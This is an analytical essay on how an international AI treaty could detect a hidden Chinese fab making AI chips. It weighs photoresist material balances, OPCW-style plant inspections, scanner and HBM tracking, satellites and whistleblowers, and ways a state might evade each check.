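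The rules for Schedule 2 chemicals are a better model than lowering the general threshold to a few kilograms, which would bring in thousands of drug companies, paint makers and university laboratories. The Schedule 2 rules apply to named chemicals, and for the most sensitive of these the threshold is already in kilograms. They also cover "processing", which includes mixing and purifying, so similar rules would bring in the blending plants.

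### A version for chip chemicals

A chip treaty could name perhaps a dozen products and set a small threshold for each. It might require declarations from any site that handled more than 100 litres of ArF resist a year, 5 kilograms of its resin or 500 grams of its photoacid generator. A state would then need at least 30 sites below the threshold to supply the hidden fab with any one of these materials. The drawback is that some research laboratories would have to file reports.

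The list would have to define products by what they do, because companies often change their formulas. For example, it could cover any light-sensitive liquid that works at 193 nanometres. Inspectors should be able to test for this without learning the recipe. KrF resins absorb too much light at that wavelength, so inspectors could usually tell the type by shining 193-nanometre light through a thin film of the resin.

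| Plants that would declare | What they would report | What inspectors would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Photoresist and coating blenders | Litres of each product, resin used, stocks, buyers | Weight of resin used, number of bottles filled |
| Resin and photoacid makers | Kilograms of each product, stocks, buyers | Weight of each batch, monomers bought |
| Precursor and specialty gas makers | Cylinders filled with each listed product, buyers | Cylinder weights and serial numbers |
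| Acid purifiers | Tonnes of chip-grade acid, buyers | Flow through the purification units |
| Wafer makers | 300 mm wafers shipped, buyers | Weight of crystal grown, serial marks on wafers |

Blending plants matter most. Inspectors would weigh the drums of resin in storage, compare them with the purchase records, read the batch sheets and count the filled bottles. Each kilogram of resin makes about 28 litres of resist, so the resin a plant uses should account for its output. Inspectors would then compare the plant's sales with what the fabs reported receiving.

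Inspecting acid purifiers would add little, because nearly every fab buys from them. Wafers have many buyers too, and the hidden fab's 60,000 a year would be less than 0.2 per cent of China's demand, which is too small for any estimate based on weight to detect. But makers can mark each wafer with a serial number, so inspectors could trace individual wafers if they also tracked the used ones that fabs polish and reuse.

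Visits would have to be longer and more frequent than those to the convention's "other" plants. Schedule 2 inspections last up to 96 hours, with 48 hours' notice, and are partly meant to check that nobody has diverted the chemical. An AI treaty would also have to drop the ceiling of 20 visits per country and give less than five days' notice, since a company could move a small blending line out of the building in that time.

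China could build on an existing administration. Every member of the convention has a national authority that collects declarations from companies. Britain's authority deals with about 350 organisations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. China's is part of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, has an online reporting system and can call on city and county offices in areas with a large chemical industry. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) shows that China, unlike many members, filed on time for both years.

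### How accurate would the records have to be?

Even if nobody cheated, supply and declared use would never match exactly, because scales drift, bottles break and fabs estimate some of what they pour away. Inspectors would need to set an alarm threshold for the gap that is high enough to avoid repeatedly accusing honest operators but low enough to catch a hidden fab.

Suppose that the errors in a year's balance follow the usual bell curve, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the error) of σ tonnes. To limit false alarms to 5 per cent, inspectors would set the alarm at 1.645σ. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching a real diversion, the diversion has to be another 1.645σ above the alarm level. So:

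missing amount ≥ 1.645σ + 1.645σ ≈ 3.3σ

For the hidden fab's 4.2 tonnes, σ can be at most 4.2 ÷ 3.3, or about 1.27 tonnes. If the records are accurate to 3 per cent of yearly use, their error exceeds that limit once yearly use exceeds about 42 tonnes.

SMIC's advanced lines also use 42 tonnes by the earlier estimate, so records accurate to 3 per cent would be just good enough if those lines were the only buyers. But other fabs use ArF resist too. Based on figures from the wafer maker Eswin, China's demand for 300-millimetre wafers is about 3 million a month. If the average wafer gets five coats of ArF resist at 2 millilitres each, the country uses about 360 tonnes a year. The five coats are a guess, since older logic chips need only a few and some memory chips need more, but a national total in the hundreds of tonnes seems likely.

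| Where inspectors draw the balance | Yearly ArF resist | Accuracy needed to catch 4.2 tonnes | Smallest diversion that 3% records would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small resist plant | 10 tonnes | 13% | 1 tonne |
| SMIC's advanced lines | 42 tonnes | 3% | 4.2 tonnes |
| A plant with Nata's stated capacity | 50 tonnes | 2.5% | 5 tonnes |
| All Chinese fabs | About 360 tonnes | 0.35% | About 36 tonnes |

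Nationwide, records accurate to within 3 per cent would reliably reveal a diversion only if it could supply about 42,000 wafers a month, more than eight times the hidden fab's output. If China built the extra 500,000 wafers a month of advanced capacity that Nikkei's sources describe, national use would more than double and even larger diversions could go unnoticed.

The same check works much better at a single plant. If one company the size of Nata secretly supplied all 4.2 tonnes, inspectors with records accurate to 3 per cent would have about an 88 per cent chance of noticing. At a plant making 10 tonnes a year, the missing resist would be 42 per cent of output, and almost any bookkeeping would reveal it. Inspectors should therefore check each plant separately before adding up the national figures.

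A state could respond by taking a little from every plant. Whether this would work depends on whether the errors in the plants' records are related. Unrelated errors partly cancel, so if ten plants of equal size each had a 3 per cent error in their records, the error in their combined total would be only about 1 per cent. But if inspectors assumed that fabs use 2 millilitres per coat and the true figure was 1.9, the balance would be 5 per cent out however many fabs they visited, because every site would share the same error. A state hiding a diversion would try to create a shared error, perhaps by having every fab report slightly too much waste.

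The 3 per cent figure is an assumption. A blending plant that weighs its drums could probably do better, but a fab might do worse because it wastes most of its resist.

Counting bottles would avoid some of these errors. The national total of 360 tonnes would fill about 95,000 bottles of 3.8 litres, fewer than a parcel company handles in a day. The hidden fab's share would be about 1,100 bottles. Inspectors could put a numbered, tamper-evident tag on each bottle at the filling line, have fabs scan it on arrival and collect the empties. A hidden fab could still get resist from other fabs' partly used bottles, or from a filling line that inspectors did not know about.

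### Hidden lines, false books and trade secrets

A secret filling line is the most serious problem, because the hidden fab needs only about 80 litres of resist a week. A single clean room with some tanks, filters and a filling machine could mix that much. A week's supply contains about 3 kilograms of resin, which a pilot reactor could make. Declarations would not reveal such a line, and random visits to declared plants would find it only if it was at one of those plants.

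Expertise would be harder to hide. A state would need chemists who had already made a working ArF resist, and only a few Chinese companies employ any, including Nata, Xuzhou B&C and Dinglong. Inspectors could ask for access to every building on those companies' sites and the right to interview staff. The state would also have to test the resist on an immersion scanner, so a secret blending line would need regular help from a fab. It could still run a line in an unmarked building with staff borrowed from one of these companies, and finding that would probably take a tip from an informer or an intelligence agency.

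Inspectors could also visit the right plant and be shown false records if buyers and sellers collude. In other industries a seller's records can expose a dishonest buyer, but here both might be following instructions from the same government. China's authority for the convention is part of the ministry that also oversees the country's chip industry. False domestic records might match better than honest ones. When the OPCW compared what exporting and importing states had declared for 2023, the declarations did not agree for 567 of the 807 larger transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. Most of those discrepancies are presumably due to bad paperwork, so a perfect match across dozens of Chinese companies should not reassure inspectors much.

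Syria shows that a determined government can keep its declaration incomplete for years. The OPCW's staff found so many gaps in Syria's first declaration that the government amended it 20 times, adding a weapons production plant and four research sites. The staff still judged it incomplete when the government fell in December 2024. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), more than 100 places may have been involved in the programme, and 19 of the 26 questions the staff had raised since 2014 remained open in March 2026. The new government has cooperated and handed over 34 boxes of documents. Even so, 75 undeclared cylinders that inspectors went to examine in January 2026 had apparently gone to a scrapyard a month earlier.

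Inspectors found that Syria's declaration was false, although they could not establish the whole truth. Finding a false declaration might be enough for an AI treaty, if the other members were willing to act on an unexplained discrepancy. To keep false books consistent, a state would have to falsify resin purchases, batch sheets, bottle counts, fab deliveries and waste records, and each record would give inspectors another chance to find a contradiction. Records from foreign-owned plants would be harder to falsify, since their parent companies may hold copies of the sales records abroad.

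Companies would also object that inspectors might steal their recipes, a reasonable fear when a formula takes years to develop and the inspectors might include chemists from Japan. Under the convention, a state can reject individual inspectors in advance, and managed access would suit a resist plant fairly well, because inspectors need to know how much of a product the plant made but not what is in it. Companies could replace the names of ingredients with codes, as long as the weights still added up.

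The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a technique that might go further. Two parties agree on a computer program, each enters its private data, and both see only the result. Resist makers and fabs could enter their figures, and inspectors would receive only the difference between them. The board warns that the technology may not withstand every attack by a state. It also would not stop a company from entering false numbers, so inspectors would still have to visit plants and check the figures at their source.

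The cost would be modest by the standards of the chip industry. If 30 plants made resist or its ingredients and each were inspected four times a year, the inspections would take about 2,200 inspector-days, assuming 18 per visit, the OPCW's average for Schedule 2 plants in 2024. That is roughly what the OPCW used for all its industry inspections in 2024. Its entire verification budget for 2026 is €33.2 million.

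Getting members to pay may be harder. By November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its dues (Deutsch 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). The agency said it might have to pause destroying banned munitions in Syria. A similar shortfall under a chip treaty could give a state time to build up an undeclared stock, so the treaty should collect its inspection money several years in advance.

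Starting small would also help. Baker found that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones, which gave governments time to get used to inspections. A chip treaty could begin with the blending plants, while foreign suppliers' records are still good enough to check the plants against.

### An AI inspectorate modelled on the OPCW

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) suggests the OPCW as a model for inspecting AI, but does not consider chemical plants. The proposal grew out of a two-day research event run by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, and used a database of 99 verification arrangements from 33 arms control treaties signed between 1959 and 2015.

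They found that countries in two-party treaties nearly always inspect each other, while treaties with many members are about ten times as likely to use an international body. They also found that international bodies use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. They therefore propose a new organisation for AI, structured like the OPCW, with a global monitoring network like the one that detects nuclear tests.

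The network would collect data on power grids, semiconductor exports, and the use of cloud computing, along with whatever companies volunteered. Inspectors would follow up anomalies and requests from member states on site, and would routinely visit the most important facilities. Some anomalies in computing would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, without any government having to make an accusation.

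The automatic trigger is the most useful idea for chip materials. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states don't request challenge inspections when the suspect has a great power behind it. China is a great power itself, so governments would be at least as reluctant to accuse it. The OPCW's staff can't always act when no state asks them to. When allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan reached the OPCW, its head told members the staff had no authority to act on their own initiative.

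A material balance could supply the trigger, since it produces a number that the treaty could compare with an agreed limit. The limit would need care, because false alarms add up. If inspectors checked ten materials a year, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, an honest state would have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5 per cent across all ten, the limit for each would have to be higher, and the error in the resist balance could be no more than about 1 tonne instead of 1.27. Alternatively, if an alarm led only to a short visit, a 20 per cent false-alarm rate for resist might be acceptable, and records with an error of 1.7 tonnes would still give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the hidden fab. An automatic visit would also be less insulting if everyone knew that an honest state had a one-in-five chance of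 receiving one each year.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues see two problems with copying the OPCW for AI, both of which should matter less for chemical plants. The first is that inspectors at the OPCW and the IAEA earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspecting a resist plant takes chemists and accountants, whom an international body can afford. The second is that AI changes so quickly that inspectors would have to keep rewriting their procedures. Resist formulas change too, but inspectors could weigh drums and count bottles whatever the formula.

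Political consent is a bigger obstacle. China has accepted more industry inspections under the convention than any other country, 475 by April 2023, so its chemical companies are used to foreign inspectors. But its foreign ministry insisted that year that improvements to inspections should not add to the burden on industry. In *China's Position Paper on Upholding Multilateralism, Solidarity and Cooperation at the OPCW* (2025), the ministry called for reform of the inspection system and for decisions by consensus. An AI treaty would need the same government to accept longer visits, shorter notice and inspections that no vote could stop.

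## Would a treaty have to depend on chemical plants, or could it watch something else?

Inspecting chemical plants would need China's cooperation for as long as the treaty lasted, and inspectors could still miss a small filling line in an unmarked building. But a hidden fab also needs machines, electricity and several hundred trained staff, and its processors need memory chips and a data centre to run in. Inspectors could look for any of these, though Chinese firms are replacing some foreign suppliers here too.

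Wasil and colleagues sort verification methods by the cooperation they require. Governments can use some, such as satellite imaging, on their own. Others need a state to let inspectors in, and a third group needs an agreement about advanced hardware. Chemical-plant inspections are in the second group, so a state could end them at once by keeping inspectors out.

### Lithography machines

Machines make up 70–80 per cent of the $10–20 billion cost of a new fab, according to IAPS. Even a fab costing a tenth as much would need roughly a billion dollars' worth of machines, and the immersion scanners are the ones to track.

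The hidden fab imagined earlier would need about two immersion scanners. Making 60,000 wafers a year, at 35 immersion exposures each, takes 2.1 million exposures, or about 5,800 a day. Two scanners could do that if each averaged 3,000 a day, allowing for stoppages. China has about 350 scanners, so the fab would need only 0.6 per cent of them.

Scanners are easier to account for than photoresist because they come in whole numbers, carry serial numbers and weigh many tonnes. Inspectors who saw every scanner on ASML's delivery list would know whether two were missing, while a gap that small in photoresist would be indistinguishable from spills and rounding errors. ASML could supply the list without China's permission, but inspectors would need permission to see the machines.

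ASML's service visits could also help, since an engineer who repairs a scanner learns where it is. AEI wants Western governments to restrict servicing of the DUV machines already in China. That might slow Chinese chipmaking, but it would also end the visits.

Foreign records of other machines should still cover much of China's advanced capacity. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's network of fabs would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment.

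Chinese toolmakers are reducing this dependence. They supplied about 35 per cent of the equipment installed in Chinese fabs in 2025, and the lithography company Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) claims that more than 90 per cent of its key components are domestic, though both figures omit a lot.

The 35 per cent figure rose ten points in a year, which suggests that it describes new purchases. Fabs keep machines for many years, so the Chinese share of everything in use must be lower. The figure also averages across chip generations and types of machine. DBS's figures for etching machines, for example, are far lower for advanced processes than for older ones. A machine also counts as Chinese if a Chinese company sold it, whatever foreign parts it contains.

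SMEE's figure does cover parts, but it comes from the company itself. If SMEE counts parts by number, a bracket counts as much as a lens, and the scanner still won't run without the last few parts. The percentage also doesn't show how fine a pattern the machine prints, how often it breaks down or how many SMEE can build.

A hidden fab would need only the first few good scanners China makes. Shanghai Aishengna, a state-backed company, has delivered five immersion scanners, which are now being tested. Two would be enough if they could print 7-nanometre layers reliably, but the tests are at 28 nanometres, so there is no evidence yet that they can. ASML has no record of these machines, so its list could become incomplete while China still imports nearly all its scanners.

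### Inside the declared fabs

Inspectors in a declared fab could look for a hidden production line and check how many wafers the fab really processes. Scher and Thiergart would use human inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits, partly to confirm that each fab has the capacity it claims.

A permanent inspector presence has precedents. The commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories for 13 years. They could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a missile and x-ray some of them, but could not enter the factories. The United States keeps two resident inspectors at each of its commercial nuclear power plants.

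Watching the gates would work less well for chips. The 830 wafers needed for 10,000 working chips weigh only about 106 kilograms, so inspectors would have to follow wafers inside the building. They could fit their own counters to the scanners and resist-coating machines. The counters would record every exposure and coat, whoever built the machine, so localisation would hardly affect them. They would also give inspectors a measured figure for declared resist use, which limits the accuracy of a material balance.

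Chipmakers would resist showing their processes to foreign inspectors. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a paper about detecting tampering in chip production, proposes neutral third-party verifiers and ways of sharing data that protect trade secrets. It also concludes that no single technique gives enough protection.

China would have to admit these inspectors, as it would at chemical plants. There are far fewer advanced fabs than chemical plants, but a fab's process is probably more sensitive. Inspectors in declared fabs also could not find an undeclared one in another city.

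### Memory and packaging

An AI processor usually sits beside several stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), that supply it with data quickly. Without HBM, the processor would spend much of its time waiting for data. Koopmanschap and Barten name only three producers: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States.

HBM would in one respect be a better guide to AI chip output than resist, because each accelerator contains a fixed number of stacks, while some resist evaporates or spins off the wafer. If each accelerator carried four stacks, the hidden fab's 720,000 chips a year would need about 2.9 million. Few other products use HBM, so inspectors would have little other demand to subtract.

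However, HBM can be stored for years, so a state could buy it before a treaty began. China's memory makers are also developing their own, and import records would become less useful as they succeeded. If China consented, inspectors could then count HBM stacks at Chinese memory plants.

Inspectors could watch packaging, the step that joins processor and memory in one unit. TSMC dominates the advanced packaging used in leading accelerators, but it would not package chips for a secret Chinese fab. China would use a domestic plant, which might also handle legal chips. If it did, inspectors there could compare the processors coming in with the declared fabs' output. They would miss a separate hidden packaging line, which would be easier to build than a fab.

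### What outsiders can see from a distance

Satellites can be used to look for data centres without anyone's permission, and localisation doesn't affect them. Their main weakness is that they can miss small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of software that picks out data centres in satellite images. The software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size. They caution that this is a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

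The hidden fab would draw about 7 megawatts, below that threshold. The comparison is rough, because a fab does not look like a data centre. It needs gas tanks, water-treatment equipment and large exhaust systems, which an analyst might recognise. But many ordinary factories have some of these, and experts disagreed about what North Korea was doing at Kangson even after they had found the building. A hidden production line inside a known fab might not be visible from above.

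A fab's electricity records would show a load that barely changes between day and night, but so would those of smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and data centres. Inspectors would need records from Chinese grid companies, which the state owns, so access would again depend on the government.

Air sampling would probably miss a small hidden fab. Fabs release fluorinated gases that stay in the atmosphere for centuries, and such gases can sometimes be traced from abroad. In 2019, scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to attribute about 7,000 tonnes a year of unreported emissions of CFC-11, a related gas banned because it destroys ozone, to eastern China. But a fab like the hidden one might use only tens of tonnes of fluorinated gas a year, and treatment equipment can destroy most of that before it leaves the building. China's declared fabs, display factories and aluminium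 smelters also release some of the same gases, which would make the remainder hard to distinguish.

### People who know

Whistleblowers could reveal almost anything, including a hidden photoresist production line or falsified accounts. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, rate whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use. How well the programmes work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

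If a hidden fab had 400 staff, and each had a 0.5 per cent chance of informing someone abroad in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be:

1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

At 0.1 per cent each, it would be about 33 per cent. Both results are probably too high because they assume that people decide separately, while a state can choose loyal staff and frighten all of them at once. Localisation may help here, though, because if a state replaces foreign resist with a secret Chinese supply, more chemists and drivers have to know about it.

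Foreign governments can receive tips without China's agreement, but they would need it to interview staff in China. Hussein Kamel's defection from Iraq shows how much one insider can add to evidence from import records.

### Following the finished chips

Secret chips are of little use unless they are running, and a treaty could watch for the power they draw. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, draw about 10 megawatts, or 1 kilowatt each. A serious violation might take 500,000 chips like Huawei's. At half a kilowatt each, they would draw 250 megawatts, about 35 times as much as the hidden fab.

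A single site of that size would be hard to hide. But a state could spread the chips over 250 buildings of 1 megawatt each, whose cooling equipment would look like a hospital's or hotel's. Training a model across all the chips would then be slower, though methods for training over weaker connections are improving.

Chipmakers can also help locate chips. Nvidia plans location checks for companies outside the United States that rent out its chips, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Nvidia has given no start date. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which could place a chip in a city but not in a building. The checks might expose smuggled Nvidia chips, but chips from a hidden Chinese fab would not have the tool. The more China relies on its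 own chips, the less of its computing power the checks would cover.

A national count of chips would be too rough to reveal one fab. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to computing power equal to about 2.8 million H100s, with a 90 per cent range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Even if each of the 720,000 chips the hidden fab makes in a year matched an H100, which is a generous assumption, they would equal less than a quarter of the width of that range.

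| What inspectors watch | What it could reveal | Whose consent it needs | Does localisation weaken it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants | Resist or resin missing from declared plants | China's | No |
| Immersion scanners | Missing machines | The Netherlands for sales records, China for a count | Yes, once Chinese scanners print advanced layers |
| Declared fabs | Hidden lines and unreported wafers | China's | Hardly |
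| HBM | More accelerators than declared | South Korea and the United States for sales, China for its own plants | Yes |
| Packaging plants | Processors from an unknown source | China's | Hardly |
| Satellite images | New buildings and cooling equipment | Nobody's | No |
| Electricity records | Large constant loads | China's | No |
| Fab emissions | Probably not one small fab | Nobody's, from stations abroad | No |
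| Whistleblowers | Almost anything | Nobody's for tips, China's for interviews | No, and it may help |
| Location of finished chips | Smuggled or diverted foreign chips | The chipmaker's and the owner's | Yes |

### Where the published plans put their weight

Article VI of the 2025 draft agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would have an international body monitor each stage of AI chip production, from making the processor and its HBM to packaging, testing and assembly. Any facility the body could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Sales of chips between members would normally go ahead, but sales of AI chipmaking machines would need the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. The rules differ because chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, while machines can keep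 producing chips after a country leaves the treaty.

Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring HBM, processor fabs and the later stages first, along with inputs such as EUV machines. They are confident in this approach because few companies are involved, though they concede that China has an emerging supply chain of its own. Tracking EUV machines would not reveal the hidden fab in this scenario, which uses only DUV. If monitoring failed altogether, they propose banning production of new AI chips, but inspectors would still have to check that no fab was making them.

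The draft would also require states to declare any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. If each of the hidden fab's chips had half the performance of an H100, three wafers would supply enough chips to exceed that threshold. A strict treaty could therefore allow very few chips to go missing, although building a fab to make only three wafers would be absurd.

Baker and colleagues deal mainly with how states use chips. They describe six largely independent layers of checks:

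1. security features built into AI chips
2. taps that read the data passing between chips
3. sensors that measure things like power use
4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence

Baker and colleagues call satellite images a useful supplement to these layers. The technical layers need more development. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a version of the third technical layer by comparing the current a chip draws with a reference for the work its owner has declared. But inspectors can only put a sensor on a chip they have found. The three layers that depend on people are therefore the most relevant for a hidden fab.

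A treaty may at first have to rely mostly on methods like inspectors and satellites, even for declared data centres. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools are not ready. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on those methods.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem into stopping violations at monitored sites, keeping new chips from leaving the system, and finding hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. They think nobody could secretly build a fab for frontier AI chips today, but this depends on how much computing power a violation takes. As better algorithms reduce that amount, a smaller and simpler fab would be enough. To prepare for this, they recommend tracking chipmaking machines as well as chips.

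They also expect a covert fab to remain easier to find than the data centre using its chips, even though a year's output of chips needs far more power than the fab. A state can scatter chips over many buildings, but not a fab. Their paper does not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which matters a great deal when the suspected fab is in China.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario, written as a recommendation, in which the two countries make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who helped write the scenario, explains how the deal works. Auditors in the few factories that can make AI chips, including SMIC's, would ensure that new chips went only to data centres that both sides could inspect. The planners estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of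 existing chips, and that a state using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

The world has chips equal to about 20 million H100s, so the missing 1.5 per cent would equal about 300,000. If each chip from the hidden fab again equals half an H100, the fab would add the equivalent of 360,000 H100s in a year, more than doubling the secret stock. Auditors inside SMIC would not see the fab's chips if it were elsewhere.

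### Were materials ever the main check?

None of these plans relies on photoresist, and Scher and Thiergart doubted that raw materials were worth tracking. For diversion within declared fabs, then, China's progress in chemicals probably takes away a check that no treaty was going to use. Inspectors who can count exposures on every scanner have less need to estimate them from the amount of resist used.

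The argument is weaker for a fab that nobody has declared. Confidence in several of the plans rests on a few foreign companies' dominance of chipmaking, and China is trying to end its dependence on those companies in materials, machines and memory at once. Koopmanschap and Barten think chipmaking is unlikely to become less concentrated in the coming years. That may be true for the world's best chips, but one small fab might still be able to run on Chinese supplies.

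Some invented probabilities show how much is at stake. Let a material balance have a 30 per cent chance of exposing a hidden fab each year, and let all the other checks together have an 80 per cent chance. If they work independently, the fab escapes for a year with a probability of:

0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14

Without the material balance, the chance of missing the fab in a given year rises to 20 per cent, and its chance of escaping for two years rises from about 2 to 4 per cent. That could be an acceptable risk for a treaty. But if records of foreign machines and HBM also lose their value, the remaining checks might have only a 50 per cent chance of finding the fab each year, which would give it a 25 per cent chance of escaping for two years. Losing the material records is more serious because other foreign records are likely to become less useful in the same decade.

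Some of the replacement has to come from governments' own intelligence. IFP, a Washington think-tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without the other side's help, which would be useful whatever China agreed to. The rest depends on access, and chemical plants are a poor place to focus most of that effort. If China let inspectors live in its fabs, it would already have accepted something more intrusive than weighing resin, and adding a few dozen blending and resin plants would be a small further concession. If it kept them out of the fabs, inspecting resist plants alone would give them a figure for declared output but no reliable measure of declared use to compare it with.

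A treaty should therefore rely mainly on monitoring fabs and scanners, and use the chemical plants as a secondary check. Counting the scanners is most urgent, because the count is complete only while nearly all of China's immersion scanners come from ASML. A deal made in 2029, as in *AI 2040*, would leave about a year to check Chinese resist declarations against good Japanese sales records, and perhaps not much longer to count the scanners before Chinese-made ones are good enough to matter.
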